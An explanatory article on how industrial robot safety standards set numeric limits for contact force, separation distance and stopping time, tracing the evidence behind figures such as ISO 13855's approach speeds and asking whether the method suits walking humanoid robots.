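# How industrial robot standards set numeric human-safety limits, and whether the method works for humanoids

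## What a numeric safety limit is and how robot standards use it

Safety standards for industrial robots set numeric limits for force, speed, distance or time that a machine must keep to while people are near it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the main standards. One of the simplest examples is in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, the standard for robot manufacturers, which has a category for small, weak robots called Class I. A Class I robot has an arm of at most 10 kg, exerts at most 50 newtons (roughly the weight of 5 kg) and moves at no more than 250 millimetres per second, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026). A robot that exceeds any of these limits is in Class II, and the parts of its control system that protect people must be more reliable than in Class I.

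A limit such as 50 newtons usually comes from measurements on people, a decision about how much of the population to protect, and a calculation that converts the data on human bodies into a rule for a machine. Engineers developed this method for robot arms with a fixed base. Companies now want to use humanoids, which are mobile robots with arms and a roughly human shape, in warehouses and homes. The humanoids considered here balance actively on two legs and run learned policies, which are controllers trained on data or in simulation. Whether limits for arms can protect people around these robots depends on what the limits assume.

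### Risk assessment and the three types of standard

Machine safety starts from risk. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), the general standard with the number ISO 12100, defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. A designer works through five steps in order:

1. determine the limits of the machine, which here means its intended use, space and lifetime, plus any misuse that the designer can reasonably foresee;
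2. identify the hazards;
3. estimate the risk from each one;
4. evaluate the risk and decide whether it needs reducing;
5. eliminate the hazard or reduce the risk with protective measures.

The designer repeats the loop as often as necessary and assumes that a hazard with no protective measure will eventually hurt someone.

Numeric limits help most at the fourth step. Suppose a robot arm can trap a hand against a table. A published limit gives engineers a common answer for how much force is tolerable. Working that out from scratch at every installation would take a long time, and two engineers would probably disagree. Someone still has to do the risk assessment to identify that the arm can trap a hand there.

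ISO 12100 is also in the top layer of a three-layer system of standards. Type-A standards, such as ISO 12100, give concepts and principles for all machinery. Type-B standards cover one safety aspect, such as safety distances, or one kind of safeguard, across many kinds of machine. Type-C standards give detailed requirements for a particular machine or group of machines, and take precedence where they differ from type-A or type-B standards. ISO 13855, which covers where to place safeguards given how fast people approach a hazard, is type-B, and ISO 10218, the robot standard, is type-C. A robot engineer therefore follows ISO 13855 unless ISO 10218 sets a different requirement.

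### From ISO/TS 15066 to the 2025 edition

ISO 10218 has two parts because two parties usually build the final machine. Part 1 (ISO, 2025) is for the manufacturer and treats the robot as "partly completed machinery", an arm and a controller that still need a tool, a task and a workspace. Part 2 (ISO's *Robotics*, 2025) is for the integrator, the firm that installs the robot and connects it to the equipment around it.

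ISO first published Part 1 of ISO 10218 in 2006, then revised it in 2011 alongside a first edition of Part 2. The 2011 edition named four ways for people and robots to work together but, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, gave no details for carrying them out. ISO supplied these in 2016 in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification, which has less standing than a full standard. It set ISO's first limits on the force and pressure that a robot may apply to each region of the body. For nearly a decade, integrators had to use the specification alongside the standard. The revision that merged them took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025).

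ISO's catalogue still lists the specification, *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), as current but due for revision. A project entry from the German standards body, DIN's *Collaborative Safety*, lists June 2025 as the start of work on a successor, whose first part covers biomechanical thresholds and data for contact with "robots or moving machine parts". The contact limits may well change over the next few years, even if the method stays the same.

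The merger also changed what an engineer has to prove safe. Neither part uses the term "collaborative robot" any longer, and ISO says that "Only the application can be developed, verified, and validated as a collaborative application." The application is the robot together with its tool, the workpieces, the task program and the supporting machinery. It is collaborative if it contains at least one collaborative task. IDEC, a vendor of automation equipment, quotes the definition of such a task as a portion of the robot's sequence in which the robot application and the operator are within the same safeguarded space.

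The same arm can be more or less dangerous depending on its tool. Pressing a foam pad into someone's forearm with 50 newtons is a nuisance, but the same force through a screwdriver blade can break the skin. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, a critical review of the contact limits, see a practical danger behind the new wording. People may believe that a cobot, an arm built for collaborative applications, is safe by design, and then fail to put adequate controls around it.

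The task program is part of the application too, so a substantially different program makes a different application, which the earlier validation no longer clearly covers. This hardly matters for an arm that packs the same boxes for three years, but it matters a great deal for a robot sold for its ability to take on new jobs.

The ISO series covers only workplaces, including warehouses, that exclude the public or restrict its access, and where the people present are working adults. It does not cover household use or service robots that the public can reach. A robot on a mobile platform can still be an industrial robot under ISO's definition, but Part 2 does not cover hazards caused by its mobility.

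### Which numbers are requirements

Anyone who claims to follow the standard must meet the requirements in its normative clauses and annexes. Its informative annexes give guidance. The 2025 edition has numbers and measuring methods in both the normative and informative parts.

| Place in the 2025 edition | Content | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Part 1, Annex E | Force test for Class I robots | Normative |
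| Part 1, Annex H | Measurement of stopping time and distance | Normative |
| Part 2, Annex C | Reliability that each safety function needs | Normative |
| Part 2, Annex L | Separation distance | Normative |
| Part 2, Annex M | Force and pressure limits by body region | Informative |
| Part 2, Annex N | Measurement of force and pressure in contact | Informative |

The distance formula is thus binding, while the contact limits are guidance that ISO carried over from 2016, unchanged according to Zanella and colleagues. The main text requires the integrator to measure forces and pressures during contact, and refers to Annex M for the limits. Hartmann and colleagues describe the methods of ISO/TS 15066 as having become mandatory, which is right for the procedure but a little too strong for the values. An integrator with better data could presumably defend a different limit, though most will use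 the table.

BSI's *Robotics* (2025), the British edition of Part 2, presents the standard as one voluntary means of meeting the essential requirements of the EU's Machinery Directive. Once the EU's Official Journal cites the standard, compliance with its relevant normative clauses gives a presumption of conformity with the corresponding legal requirements, within the limits of the standard's scope. A household robot is outside that scope, so its maker gets no such presumption from this standard, even if the robot meets the numeric limits.

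### Ways of sharing a space

The four ways for people and robots to work together from 2011 remain, some under new names. In a monitored standstill, the robot holds still while a person is in its space, and the control system checks for any movement. In hand-guided control, an operator leads the robot by hand. Speed and separation monitoring lets the robot keep moving with a person nearby, but slows or stops it so that it always maintains the separation distance. This is the smallest distance that still gives the machine time to become safe after the person is detected. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps its force and pressure below a limit for each body region.

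Zanella and colleagues count power and force limiting as the only one of the four that accounts for physical interaction. Hand guiding also involves touch, but the operator chooses it. With power and force limiting, the robot may run into someone who wasn't expecting it, so the design has to make such contact tolerable. The contact is quasi-static if the robot clamps or presses a body part that cannot move away, and transient if it is a short impact after which the body part can move away. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, gives a trapped hand as an example of the first and a pushed upper arm as an example of the second. It adds that pressure limits matter particularly when the tool or workpiece has sharp edges.

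Speed and separation monitoring therefore sets a distance limit based on how fast someone can reach the hazard and how quickly the machine stops, while power and force limiting sets a contact limit based on how much force hurts. The choice also affects productivity. Hartmann and colleagues expect separation monitoring or an ordinary fence to remain more advantageous than limiting force for applications that need higher speeds.

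### Safety function, performance level, safe state

Some part of the machine has to enforce the numeric limit. ISO 12100 defines a safety function as a function of a machine whose failure can immediately increase the risk. For example, an arm that stacks boxes beside a walkway might have a laser scanner covering the floor around it. When someone steps into the scanner's zone, the scanner signals a safety controller, which commands a stop, and the drives and brakes bring the arm to a standstill. That whole chain is the safety function, and the standstill is the safe state, the condition to which the function brings the machine when it detects a hazard. If the scanner fails without anyone noticing, the arm keeps stacking boxes but won't stop when the next person steps into the zone.

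The performance level, defined in another standard, ISO 13849-1, grades how reliably a safety function works, from a to e, with e the highest. Engineers express this reliability as the probability of a dangerous failure per hour. BSI (2023) describes a dangerous failure as one that prevents the function from operating when required or makes it less likely to operate. According to NewTec, an engineering company, the risk assessment determines which level each function needs, and the level is higher the more the function has to reduce the risk.

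The 50-newton figure also helps determine how reliable a robot's safety functions must be. Hartmann and colleagues report that ISO requires level d for the safety functions of a Class II robot but only level b for Class I, which allows cheaper safety systems on small robots. Class I robots are too light, weak and slow to do much harm, so their protection can be less reliable.

A performance level describes only how reliably a safety function works. A level-d stop that begins when the person is already within reach of the arm is reliable but too late, so the separation distance and the performance level both have to be right.

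### From a measurement on people to a rule for a machine

Engineers set distance limits and contact limits in much the same way, starting with measurements of people. For contact, researchers at the University of Mainz pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the pressure at which it began to hurt. Zanella and colleagues trace the limits in ISO/TS 15066 to that project and to earlier recommendations from Germany's statutory accident insurers. For distance, the measurements are of how fast people walk and reach.

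People's pain thresholds differ, so a committee must then choose a statistic to set a single limit. If it chose the median, about half the people in the sample would feel pain before the robot reached its limit. A lower percentile would protect more of them but make the robot slower. The choice is a judgment about how much pain is acceptable and for how many people, which no experiment can settle.

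A pain threshold is a force or pressure on the body, but an engineer setting up a robot usually needs a speed. ISO/TS 15066 converts one into the other with a mechanical model that treats the robot and the person as two masses colliding through a spring. The Mainz team tested slow, sustained pressing rather than brief impacts, so ISO set the limits for impacts shorter than half a second to at least twice the limits for slow pressing, on the grounds that tissue tolerates brief loads better.

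Manufacturers then measure how long the robot takes to stop and how far it travels before stopping, at 33, 66 and 100 per cent of its speed, load and extension. ISO exempts robots from this measurement if they have a safety function that limits stopping time or distance. To test contact, the integrator makes the robot strike or clamp an instrument with a spring and padding that mimic flesh, looking for the worst case in the installation. Finally, the integrator sets up a safety function that keeps the robot within the resulting limits.

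An error in an early step carries through to all the later ones. If a pain threshold comes from the wrong group of people, measuring the machine carefully will not correct it. Zanella and colleagues warn that ambiguities in the standards may already lead to inconsistent risk assessments and underestimated hazards.

### The argument for carrying the method over

ISO's summary of ISO/TS 15066 excludes non-industrial robots but adds that the safety principles "can be useful to other areas of robotics". How useful they are for humanoids depends on an argument that the standards leave mostly implicit. The version below is a reconstruction from the steps above, not a passage from any standard. A numeric limit protects people if four premises hold:

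1. **The people.** The people in the measurements resemble the people near the machine.
2. **The worst case.** The machine's stop, or its contact with a person, has a worst case that someone has tested.
3. **The enforcement.** A part of known reliability enforces the limit whatever the motion planner, the software that chooses the robot's movements, commands.
4. **The setting.** Whoever validates the application knows the tasks and surroundings in advance.

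A fixed arm in a factory meets these conditions fairly well. The operators are adults, the arm stays where the integrator bolted it, and someone knows what it will pick up. The match is imperfect because healthy laboratory volunteers differ somewhat from a workforce that includes people with bad backs and bruises. For a humanoid, all four conditions are unsettled, and the answers may differ between a warehouse with trained staff and a home with a toddler.

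If a premise fails, complying with the limit is no longer good evidence that the robot is safe. The robot might still be light and slow enough never to hurt anyone, but its maker would need other evidence of that, such as new measurements on the people concerned or tests of how the machine stops and falls.

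## Separation distance and the assumed speed of an approaching person

A separation distance protects someone only if the machine becomes safe before they can reach it. Jensen and Stobbe (2016), in *Safe Distance for Machinery Actuators*, derive the usual rule for metal-stamping presses from that condition. A hand must take longer to reach the danger than the press takes to stop or finish its stroke. If the hand moves at a constant speed, the distance must therefore be greater than that speed multiplied by the time the press takes.

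ISO 13855 adds two allowances to that product. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the 2024 formula as:

S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z

S is the separation distance in millimetres and can never be less than 100. K is the approach speed that ISO assumes for a person or hand moving toward the hazard. T is the overall system response time in seconds, D_DS is how far a body part can get past the safeguard before the sensor reacts, and Z covers errors and other features of the particular installation.

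### What the terms cover

T starts when the sensor reacts to the person. Pilz splits it into the response time of the safety controls, the time until the machine stops, and a tolerance. An engineer who measures T on a real machine uses the highest of ten measurements. In ISO's definition, T ends when the machine reaches the intended risk reduction, which may be before it stops. For example, the 2010 edition let engineers treat a crushing hazard as over when the machine had 2 mm left to travel before stopping, unless it could crush someone's head.

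D_DS depends mostly on how small an object the sensor can detect. A light curtain is a row of parallel beams across an opening, and a hand can pass some way between the beams before it blocks one. For curtains whose smallest detectable object is 40 mm or less, ISO's 2010 edition set this allowance at 8 × (d − 14) mm, where d is that object's size in millimetres. The allowance is zero for a 14 mm curtain and 128 mm for a 30 mm curtain. A 70 mm sensor might miss an arm, so the allowance is 850 mm, the standard arm reach.

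Germany's statutory accident insurers (DGUV) break down Z in *3D detection zone* (2026), a guide to cameras and scanners that monitor a volume of space. Z includes errors in the measured positions of the person and the machine, errors caused by reflections, and the size of the object that has to enter the zone before the sensor reliably detects it. For vehicles, Z also covers low ground clearance and brakes that lose torque.

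These allowances can be larger than K × T. In DGUV's example, a person walks 480 mm toward a robot during its 0.3-second response time. The full separation distance is 973 mm with a sensor that detects 55 mm objects and 1,450 mm with one that detects 70 mm objects. Walking accounts for only a third of the longer distance, and most of the rest allows for the length of an arm.

### When to use which speed

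The assumed approach speed, K, is 2,000 mm/s for the upper limbs and 1,600 mm/s for walking. The engineer first calculates the separation distance, S, with the higher speed. If S is more than 500 mm, the engineer may recalculate it with 1,600 mm/s, but the new S may not be less than 500 mm.

ISO's 2010 edition gives worked examples. In one, a machine stops in 60 milliseconds and its light curtain, which has a resolution of 30 mm, responds in 30 milliseconds. The required distance is 2,000 mm/s × 0.09 s + 128 mm = 308 mm, so the calculation keeps the higher speed of 2,000 mm/s. If the machine takes 250 milliseconds to stop instead, the distance is 688 mm at that speed and 576 mm when recalculated at 1,600 mm/s.

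The reasoning is presumably that someone can reach half a metre with an arm alone but has to move their body to reach further. The 500 mm minimum prevents the switch in assumed speed from allowing a shorter distance for machines that respond more slowly. Without that minimum, and with no allowances added, a machine with a response time of 0.25 seconds would need 500 mm, while one with a response time of 0.26 seconds would need only 416 mm.

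### Where the speeds came from

The figure of 1.6 m/s was in use for presses long before anyone applied it to robots. The danger at a press is the after-reach, in which an operator starts the stroke, notices that the part is crooked, and instinctively reaches in to straighten it. In 1935 O. Löbl published an experiment on presses that operators started by pushing two levers at once, a design meant to keep both hands out of the way. Löbl used an oscillograph to measure how long it took to push the levers, let go and touch a plate where the die would be.

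*Evaluating the OSHA hand speed constant for stamping press applications* (Garnett, Davis and colleagues, 2018) reports that Löbl tested five men in 79 trials. He calculated the average speed of each reach by dividing its estimated path length by the time it took. The fastest result was 1.58 m/s, which he rounded up to 1.6 m/s and took to be roughly the maximum speed of a human hand. The number was therefore originally the maximum from a very small group, not a percentile of a population.

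Many standards bodies adopted 1.6 m/s because of Löbl's work, according to Pizatella, Etherton and colleagues (1983) in *Investigation of the after-reach hazard in two-hand controlled power press operations*. The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, added it to its press rules in 1974 as 63 inches per second. The press formula in OSHA's *Machine Guarding eTool* has much the same structure as ISO's. It multiplies a hand speed by a total response time, then adds a distance for penetration of the light curtain. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) copied the hand-speed rule in 1982 but commented that some circumstances might need a higher speed. *Revisiting the OSHA Hand Speed Constant* (Garnett, 2017) reports that ANSI and the Robotic Industries Association later applied the same value to robotic systems.

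The European history of these speeds is less well documented. It goes back to EN 999, the standard that ISO 13855 replaced in Europe. A draft from DIN (1993) was titled *Safety of machinery; hand/arm speed; approach speed of parts of the body*. The British edition of EN 999 from BSI (1999) has an annex called "Walking speeds and stride lengths", which suggests that the committee had some data on gait. But the 2010 edition of ISO 13855 cites no study for either speed, although it cites one for its table on reaching over a light curtain. It describes the speeds only as "time tested and proven in practical experience", and ISO kept that wording in 2024.

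No experiment in this chain explains why 2,000 mm/s was chosen for the arms. It is also unclear whether the 1,600 mm/s for walking came from gait measurements, the press work or both. The American press rules use 1,600 mm/s as a hand speed. ISO 13855 mostly uses it as a walking speed, though the 2010 edition also used it for hands leaving a two-hand control. DGUV says that the reaching and walking speeds rest partly on old studies, mainly at hand-fed machines such as presses.

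### Later tests of the speeds

Pizatella and colleagues, at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, repeated the after-reach experiment with eight of the institute's male employees. The men fed wooden blocks into a mock press in a steady rhythm, and at random moments a jet of air knocked a block out of place. Each man made 20 after-reaches from buttons at waist height and 20 from buttons at shoulder height. The average speeds were 0.94 m/s from the waist and 1.32 m/s from the shoulder. Several men exceeded 1.6 m/s on at least some of their reaches from the shoulder. The sound of the air jet may have alerted the men that a block had moved.

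A larger 1987 study from the same institute, by Pizatella and Moll, is better evidence because it tested 60 working machine operators. Jensen and Stobbe report that 40 per cent of them could reach faster than 1.6 m/s. According to Jensen's *Two-Hand Actuator Placement for Power Press Operation* (2017), protecting all of them would have required a constant of 3.0 m/s. The buttons would then have been so far from the die that operators would have had to lean forward on every cycle, and some with short arms could not have reached the die.

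Jensen analysed all 240 reaches from each button height, whereas Pizatella and Moll had kept only each operator's fastest of four. Jensen's percentiles therefore describe reaches rather than people. The 95th percentile was 2.14 m/s from the upper buttons and 1.88 m/s from the lower ones. By this measure ISO's 2.0 m/s looks reasonable, since it covers more than 90 per cent of reaches from either height. But the faster reaches probably aren't spread evenly among workers, and someone with fast hands may exceed the limit on most reaches.

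Garnett and colleagues measured higher speeds in young adults. Using motion capture on 30 men and 30 women aged 19 to 30, they found a 95th percentile of 1.51 m/s from the lower buttons but 2.83 m/s from the upper ones. By their figures, ISO's 2.0 m/s would cover only about a third of this group from the upper buttons. The participants were reaching into a padded wooden mock-up with no moving parts, which may have made them bolder than they would be at a real press. But the researchers also removed the fastest man, at 3.56 m/s, as a statistical outlier. That choice is questionable for a safety limit, because the fastest people are the most likely to reach the hazard before the machine stops.

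The speeds were even higher when people did not have to start with their hands on buttons. Garnett estimated that a speed constant would have to be between 3.5 and 3.9 m/s to protect 95 per cent of people in their twenties.

Jensen and Stobbe also question whether K should be a constant. They tested nine male engineering students with the buttons at various distances, and average speed rose with distance in all three button arrangements. The hand has to accelerate from rest, so a longer reach includes more time near top speed. Any single value of K will therefore be too high for some reaches and too low for others.

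The most direct support for ISO's numbers comes from an experiment by DGUV's research institute. Twenty people each did 40 cycles of assembly work at a real turntable beside a virtual robot while the system tracked their movements. DGUV concluded that the results confirmed both 1,600 mm/s for walking and 2,000 mm/s for the hands. It says the standard speeds apply to normal movements, not reflexes, and the press experiments measured something much closer to a reflex. The two sets of results are compatible if K describes ordinary work. Someone grabbing at a box that slips from a robot's gripper would move more like the press operators.

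People can also walk faster than 1.6 m/s. In *Control of interjoint coordination during the swing phase of normal gait*, participants walked at three speeds and averaged 1.87 m/s in the fastest condition.

An error in K matters more when T is longer. If a hand moves 0.8 m/s faster than ISO assumes, a machine that becomes safe in 0.09 seconds needs another 7 cm of separation, while one that takes 2 seconds needs another 1.6 m.

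### When the machine moves too

The fixed formula is for a hazard that stays in one place. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot may be moving toward the person, so the engineer has to add the robot's own travel. Pilz gives this version as:

S = (K × T) + D_DS + S_M + Z

S_M is the distance the hazard moves before it becomes safe. If the robot is moving at a steady speed v₀ when the sensor detects the person, and then brakes with constant deceleration d for a time t_m, S_M = v₀T − ½dt_m². Pilz adds a term for a machine that may still be speeding up when the sensor reacts.

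Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s toward a robot that is moving toward them at 1 m/s. The sensor and controls take 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.3 seconds. The person keeps walking for the full 0.4 seconds. The robot travels at full speed for the first 0.1 seconds and averages half that speed while it brakes. The allowances in the table are DGUV's values for a sensor that detects 70 mm objects.

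| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person's travel | 1.6 × 0.4 | 0.64 |
| Robot's travel before braking | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Robot's travel while braking | 0.5 × 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Subtotal before allowances | | 0.89 |
| Reach past the sensor | One arm length | 0.85 |
| Position error and detectable size | 0.05 + 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Total | | 1.86 |

The person contributes most of the 0.89 m even though the robot is moving toward them. Slowing the robot still shortens the distance a lot, because a slower robot stops sooner and leaves the person less time to walk toward it. At 0.5 m/s with the same deceleration, braking takes 0.15 seconds and the distance before allowances falls to about 0.49 m. A robot that slows down as someone approaches can therefore keep working when that person is closer.

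The 0.3 seconds in the example is an assumption, and a real calculation would use the robot's worst measured stop.

### What the 2024 edition added for mobile machines

The 2010 edition had no formula for a machine that drives toward someone. BSI (2024) lists a dynamic distance for mobile applications, used when the person's direction of approach is unknown, among the main changes. The formula above adds the full distances travelled by the person and the machine, which is equivalent to assuming that they are heading straight for each other. ISO has a separate calculation for when the direction is known.

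The new edition also defines a dynamic hazard, a source of harm that changes location because either the machine's parts or the whole machine moves. An arm on a wheeled base can move in both ways at once. ISO 13855 calls the matching safety function speed and separation control. The function is allowed to change the machine's path as well as its speed, so a robot could keep its distance by steering away from someone.

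Since Part 2 of ISO 10218 does not cover mobility, the moving formula is a natural starting point for humanoids, but ISO 13855 excludes approaches by running, jumping or falling, and applies only to the protection of people aged 14 and over. It also excludes ejected materials, the failure of a machine's mechanical parts, and "gravity falls", which probably means parts of the machine dropping under their own weight.

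### Running, falling and small children

Each extra metre per second of human speed adds T metres to the required distance, or 0.4 m in the worked example. For someone jogging toward the robot at 3 m/s, the distance before allowances would be 1.45 m instead of 0.89 m. If the robot only begins to react when the person is 0.89 m away, they meet about 0.23 seconds later, with the robot still moving at roughly 0.57 m/s.

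In practice, the allowances might protect the jogger. The 0.85 m allowance for an outstretched arm is spare distance if the jogger's arms are at their sides, which could be part of the reason industry has found the assumed speeds good enough. A jogger with an arm out in front doesn't have that spare distance. A separation distance also doesn't prevent someone from being hurt by running into a robot that has already stopped.

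A person falling toward the machine can exceed the reach allowance, D_DS, as well as the assumed approach speed, K. As a rough model, treat a person 1.7 m tall as a stiff pole that pivots at the feet. The horizontal speed of the head peaks at about 2.7 m/s, when the pole is about 48 degrees from upright, and the head lands 1.7 m from the feet. For a scanner that covers the floor, D_DS is at most 1.2 m, based on someone bending forward with an arm stretched out. The feet hardly move in such a fall, so a scanner at ankle height may not detect the person until most of their body is down.

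ISO's 2010 edition stated that it had no data on how fast children approach. It made the designer responsible for allowing that they "might be quicker" and that the sensor might detect them later. Where a light curtain might be used around children, the designer had to keep K at 2,000 mm/s whatever the distance and add at least 75 mm. The machine that needed 576 mm for adults would then need 763 mm, about a third more. That margin was not based on measurements of children, so it is better understood as a precaution than as an evidence-based limit.

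Small bodies can also avoid detection. DGUV's institute asked 43 schoolchildren aged 14 or over to crawl under an invisible detection zone. When the zone began 300 mm above the floor, 41 of them got under it, but at 200 mm only one did. A toddler is much smaller than any of these participants. For sensors that only have to detect a whole body, the current edition sets 200 mm as the normal maximum height for the bottom of the zone, and allows 300 mm in industry if the risk assessment supports it.

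### A hazard that walks

For a humanoid, the robot's part of the calculation is as uncertain as the person's. Calculating S_M requires a starting speed, and the part that hits someone may be moving faster than the robot's body. If a humanoid walks at 1 m/s while its hand reaches forward at 1 m/s relative to its body, the hand moves toward the person at 2 m/s. With the same reaction and braking times as before, the robot's share of the distance doubles to 0.50 m and the subtotal rises to 1.14 m.

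Those times are doubtful for a two-legged robot, because it may have to take another step or two before it can stand still, and its stopping distance depends on how long that takes. The simple version of S_M also requires a known, constant deceleration. Wheels and brakes can come close to that, but a walking robot's body speeds up and slows down during each step.

Under ISO's 2010 edition, the standard may be unusable for a machine that cannot stop partway through a cycle or that stops unpredictably. A humanoid in mid-stride could fit either description unless its maker has tested stops from every phase of its gait.

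The same edition let engineers use the machine's programmed speed and ignore faults that make it go faster. The reasoning was that an accident would require two unlikely events at once, a person reaching toward the danger and the machine overspeeding. This is plausible for a press or a fenced arm that people seldom approach, but much weaker for a robot that walks among people all day, because a single fault could then be enough to cause an accident. ISO acknowledged that single faults can be dangerous when someone is already present, and left such cases to the standards for particular machines.

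Stopping could create a new hazard if the robot loses its balance and falls toward the person. Such a fall is at least close to the "gravity falls" that ISO 13855 excludes. Keeping the calculated distance would then be no evidence that the falling robot will miss the person.

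## Stopping time of a fixed robot arm

An industrial robot arm's stopping time runs from the stop signal until the arm is completely still. The stopping distance is how far the arm moves in that time, usually given as an angle for each joint. KUKA's *KR AGILUS sixx* (2015), the specification for a family of small industrial arms, defines both this way.

The stopping time is only part of the overall system response time, T, so an integrator has to add the response times of the sensor and safety controller to the manufacturer's figure.

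### The three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop, which differ in what slows the arm and when the motors lose power. The UR10e, a cobot, uses all three, according to Universal Robots' *UR10e User Manual* (2021).

| Category | How the arm stops | When the UR10e uses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The controller cuts motor power at once and the brakes stop the arm | A fault, or a movement beyond a safety limit |
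| 1 | The motors slow the arm, then the controller cuts their power | Someone presses the emergency stop |
| 2 | The motors slow the arm and keep their power | A safeguard such as a light curtain detects someone |

In a category 1 stop, KUKA's controller cuts the power after one second, while the UR10e cuts it only after its safety system confirms that every joint is still.

A category 0 stop doesn't need working motors, so it is useful after a fault, but it is rougher than a category 1 stop. ABB's *Robot stopping distances and times* (2023) warns that the arm strays further from its programmed path. Doosan Robotics' *Measurement Methods and Conditions* notes that the shoulder and elbow of its arms turn about parallel axes, and the jolt from stopping one can make the other slip. Category 0 is not always the worst case, though. ABB says that which stop is worse depends on load, speed, application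 and wear.

### Reading a manufacturer's table

ISO's three speeds, three loads and three extensions make 27 combinations for each joint. Manufacturers generally publish data for the three joints nearest the base, which move the arm furthest. They often give a short table for category 0 stops, with speed, load and extension at their maximum, and a set of curves for category 1 stops.

The integrator finds the charts for the joint and stop category, then picks the chart for the arm's extension and the curve for its load. On that curve, the joint's speed at the moment of the stop signal gives the stopping time and angle. If the real load falls between two curves, the cautious choice is the curve for the heavier load. The integrator repeats this for every joint that moves in the task.

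KUKA's figures for category 0 stops of one arm, the KR 6 R900, show how much the installation affects stopping. The figures are for full speed, load and extension.

| Joint | On a floor or ceiling | On a wall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Axis 1 (base) | 0.507 s, 114° | 0.745 s, 163° |
| Axis 2 (shoulder) | 0.684 s, 127° | 0.404 s, 68° |
| Axis 3 (elbow) | 0.370 s, 68° | 0.387 s, 61° |

Mounting the arm on a wall lengthens the base joint's stopping time by 47 per cent, presumably because the joint then swings the arm up and down instead of sideways, so the brake has to work against gravity too. An integrator who used stopping times measured on a floor-mounted arm for a wall-mounted one would set the safeguard too close to the arm.

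If the tool is 0.9 m from the base axis, a turn of 114 degrees after the stop signal carries it nearly 1.8 m along its arc.

Basic mechanics explains the effect of speed, load and reach. Suppose a brake applies a constant torque τ to a joint turning at speed ω, and ignore gravity. If the arm and its load have a moment of inertia I about that joint, then:

braking time = Iω / τ

braking angle = Iω² / 2τ

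Doubling the speed doubles the braking time and quadruples the angle the joint turns through while braking. A load of mass m at distance r from the joint adds mr² to the moment of inertia I, so doubling the distance quadruples the amount added, while doubling the mass only doubles it. KUKA's tables are consistent with a longer arm taking longer to stop. The shoulder of the shorter KR 6 R700 stops in 0.556 seconds by KUKA's preliminary figures, compared with 0.684 seconds for the R900.

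Load and reach may matter less in a category 1 stop, because the motors can follow a planned deceleration. *Technical data*, from Yaskawa's manual for its MH24 arm, states that the category 1 stop does not depend on the arm's position or load. But ABB and Epson publish separate category 1 or emergency-stop curves for different loads, so an integrator can't assume this is true of every robot.

### Simple models of a stop

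Researchers who need to predict a stop while the robot is running often use the same simple model as the separation formula for moving machines, in which the robot continues at full speed for a reaction time and then decelerates at a constant rate. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026), for example, uses this model. The robot in the earlier worked example travelled 0.25 m before stopping from 1 m/s. With the same reaction time and deceleration, it would travel 0.80 m from 2 m/s.

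*Safe physical HRI* (2019) applied much the same model to a real arm that took 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.43 seconds to stop. It assumed that the arm averaged half its top speed while braking. A person walking at 1.6 m/s would cover 0.85 m in the total of 0.53 seconds.

The reaction time matters a lot in such models. If the base joint of the KR 6 R900 braked steadily from 360 degrees per second over the whole stopping time of 0.507 seconds, it would turn 91 degrees, but KUKA lists 114. A delay of about 0.12 seconds at full speed before steady braking would account for the difference. Without the delay, the model underestimates the stopping distance by a fifth, even though it has the right stopping time.

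Real brakes don't slow a joint perfectly evenly either. *Simulation of the stopping behavior of industrial robots* (2010), from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, modelled the arm as a set of linked bodies and the brakes as surfaces that can slide or stick. The researchers checked this model against measurements from a KUKA robot. The extra detail helps in designing a robot cell, but the simple model is easier to run many times a second.

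Calculating the stopping time during operation can also make the robot less disruptive to work with. In *An experimental evaluation of robot stopping approaches for improving fluency*, 27 volunteers repeatedly walked into the workspace of a seven-jointed arm. A controller estimated the arm's stopping time and stopped the arm if a collision was possible. Adjusting the size of the safety zones during operation made the collaboration significantly more fluent.

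### How much margin a worst case adds

A stopping time published for the worst conditions can be an average rather than a maximum. KUKA's category 0 values are averages from tests and simulation at full speed, load and extension. Yaskawa's *Stopping Angle And Time At The Emergency Stop* also gives averages for category 0. Some stops under the same conditions will therefore take longer than the published average, and both companies say that actual times may differ.

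Rainbow Robotics' *Stopping Time/Distance* shows how much repeated stops can vary. The company stopped three joints on each of seven cobots three times from full speed, using a category 1 stop. On average, the slowest of a joint's three stops took about 7 per cent longer than their mean. The largest difference was 20 per cent, for a joint that took 0.24, 0.18 and 0.18 seconds to stop. That difference is only 0.04 seconds, in which a person walks about 6 cm.

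Three stops are too few to establish a worst case. If stopping times vary at random, the next stop has about a one-in-four chance of being slower than all three. With the ten measurements that ISO 13855 calls for, the chance falls to about one in eleven. T therefore usually needs a tolerance as well, which ISO says can cover measurement uncertainty and changes in friction.

Allowing for a fault adds far more than allowing for ordinary variation. For one range of robots, Epson's *Appendix C* tells users to add 500 milliseconds to the stopping time if they take single failures into account, and to assume each joint keeps moving until it hits its mechanical stop. In the extra half-second alone, a person walks another 0.8 m.

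These margins take up factory space. ABB's *New braking distance simulator improves safety and reduces robotic cell footprint* says engineers have traditionally made robot cells too large because they couldn't predict stops exactly. ABB claims its simulation software can save up to 25 per cent of the space. This figure is the vendor's best case, and an integrator who removes the margin is relying on the simulation to include the real load and brake condition.

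The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 adds safety functions that limit a robot's stopping time and stopping distance, according to Hartmann and colleagues. An integrator can then use the limit the robot enforces instead of a value from a chart, though the robot may have to move more slowly to stay within it.

### Brake wear

KUKA and Yaskawa both recommend checking the stopping distance once a year, because brake wear depends on the application and the number of category 0 stops. A robot that makes two emergency stops a year will probably need less attention than one that cuts its power every time someone crosses a light curtain.

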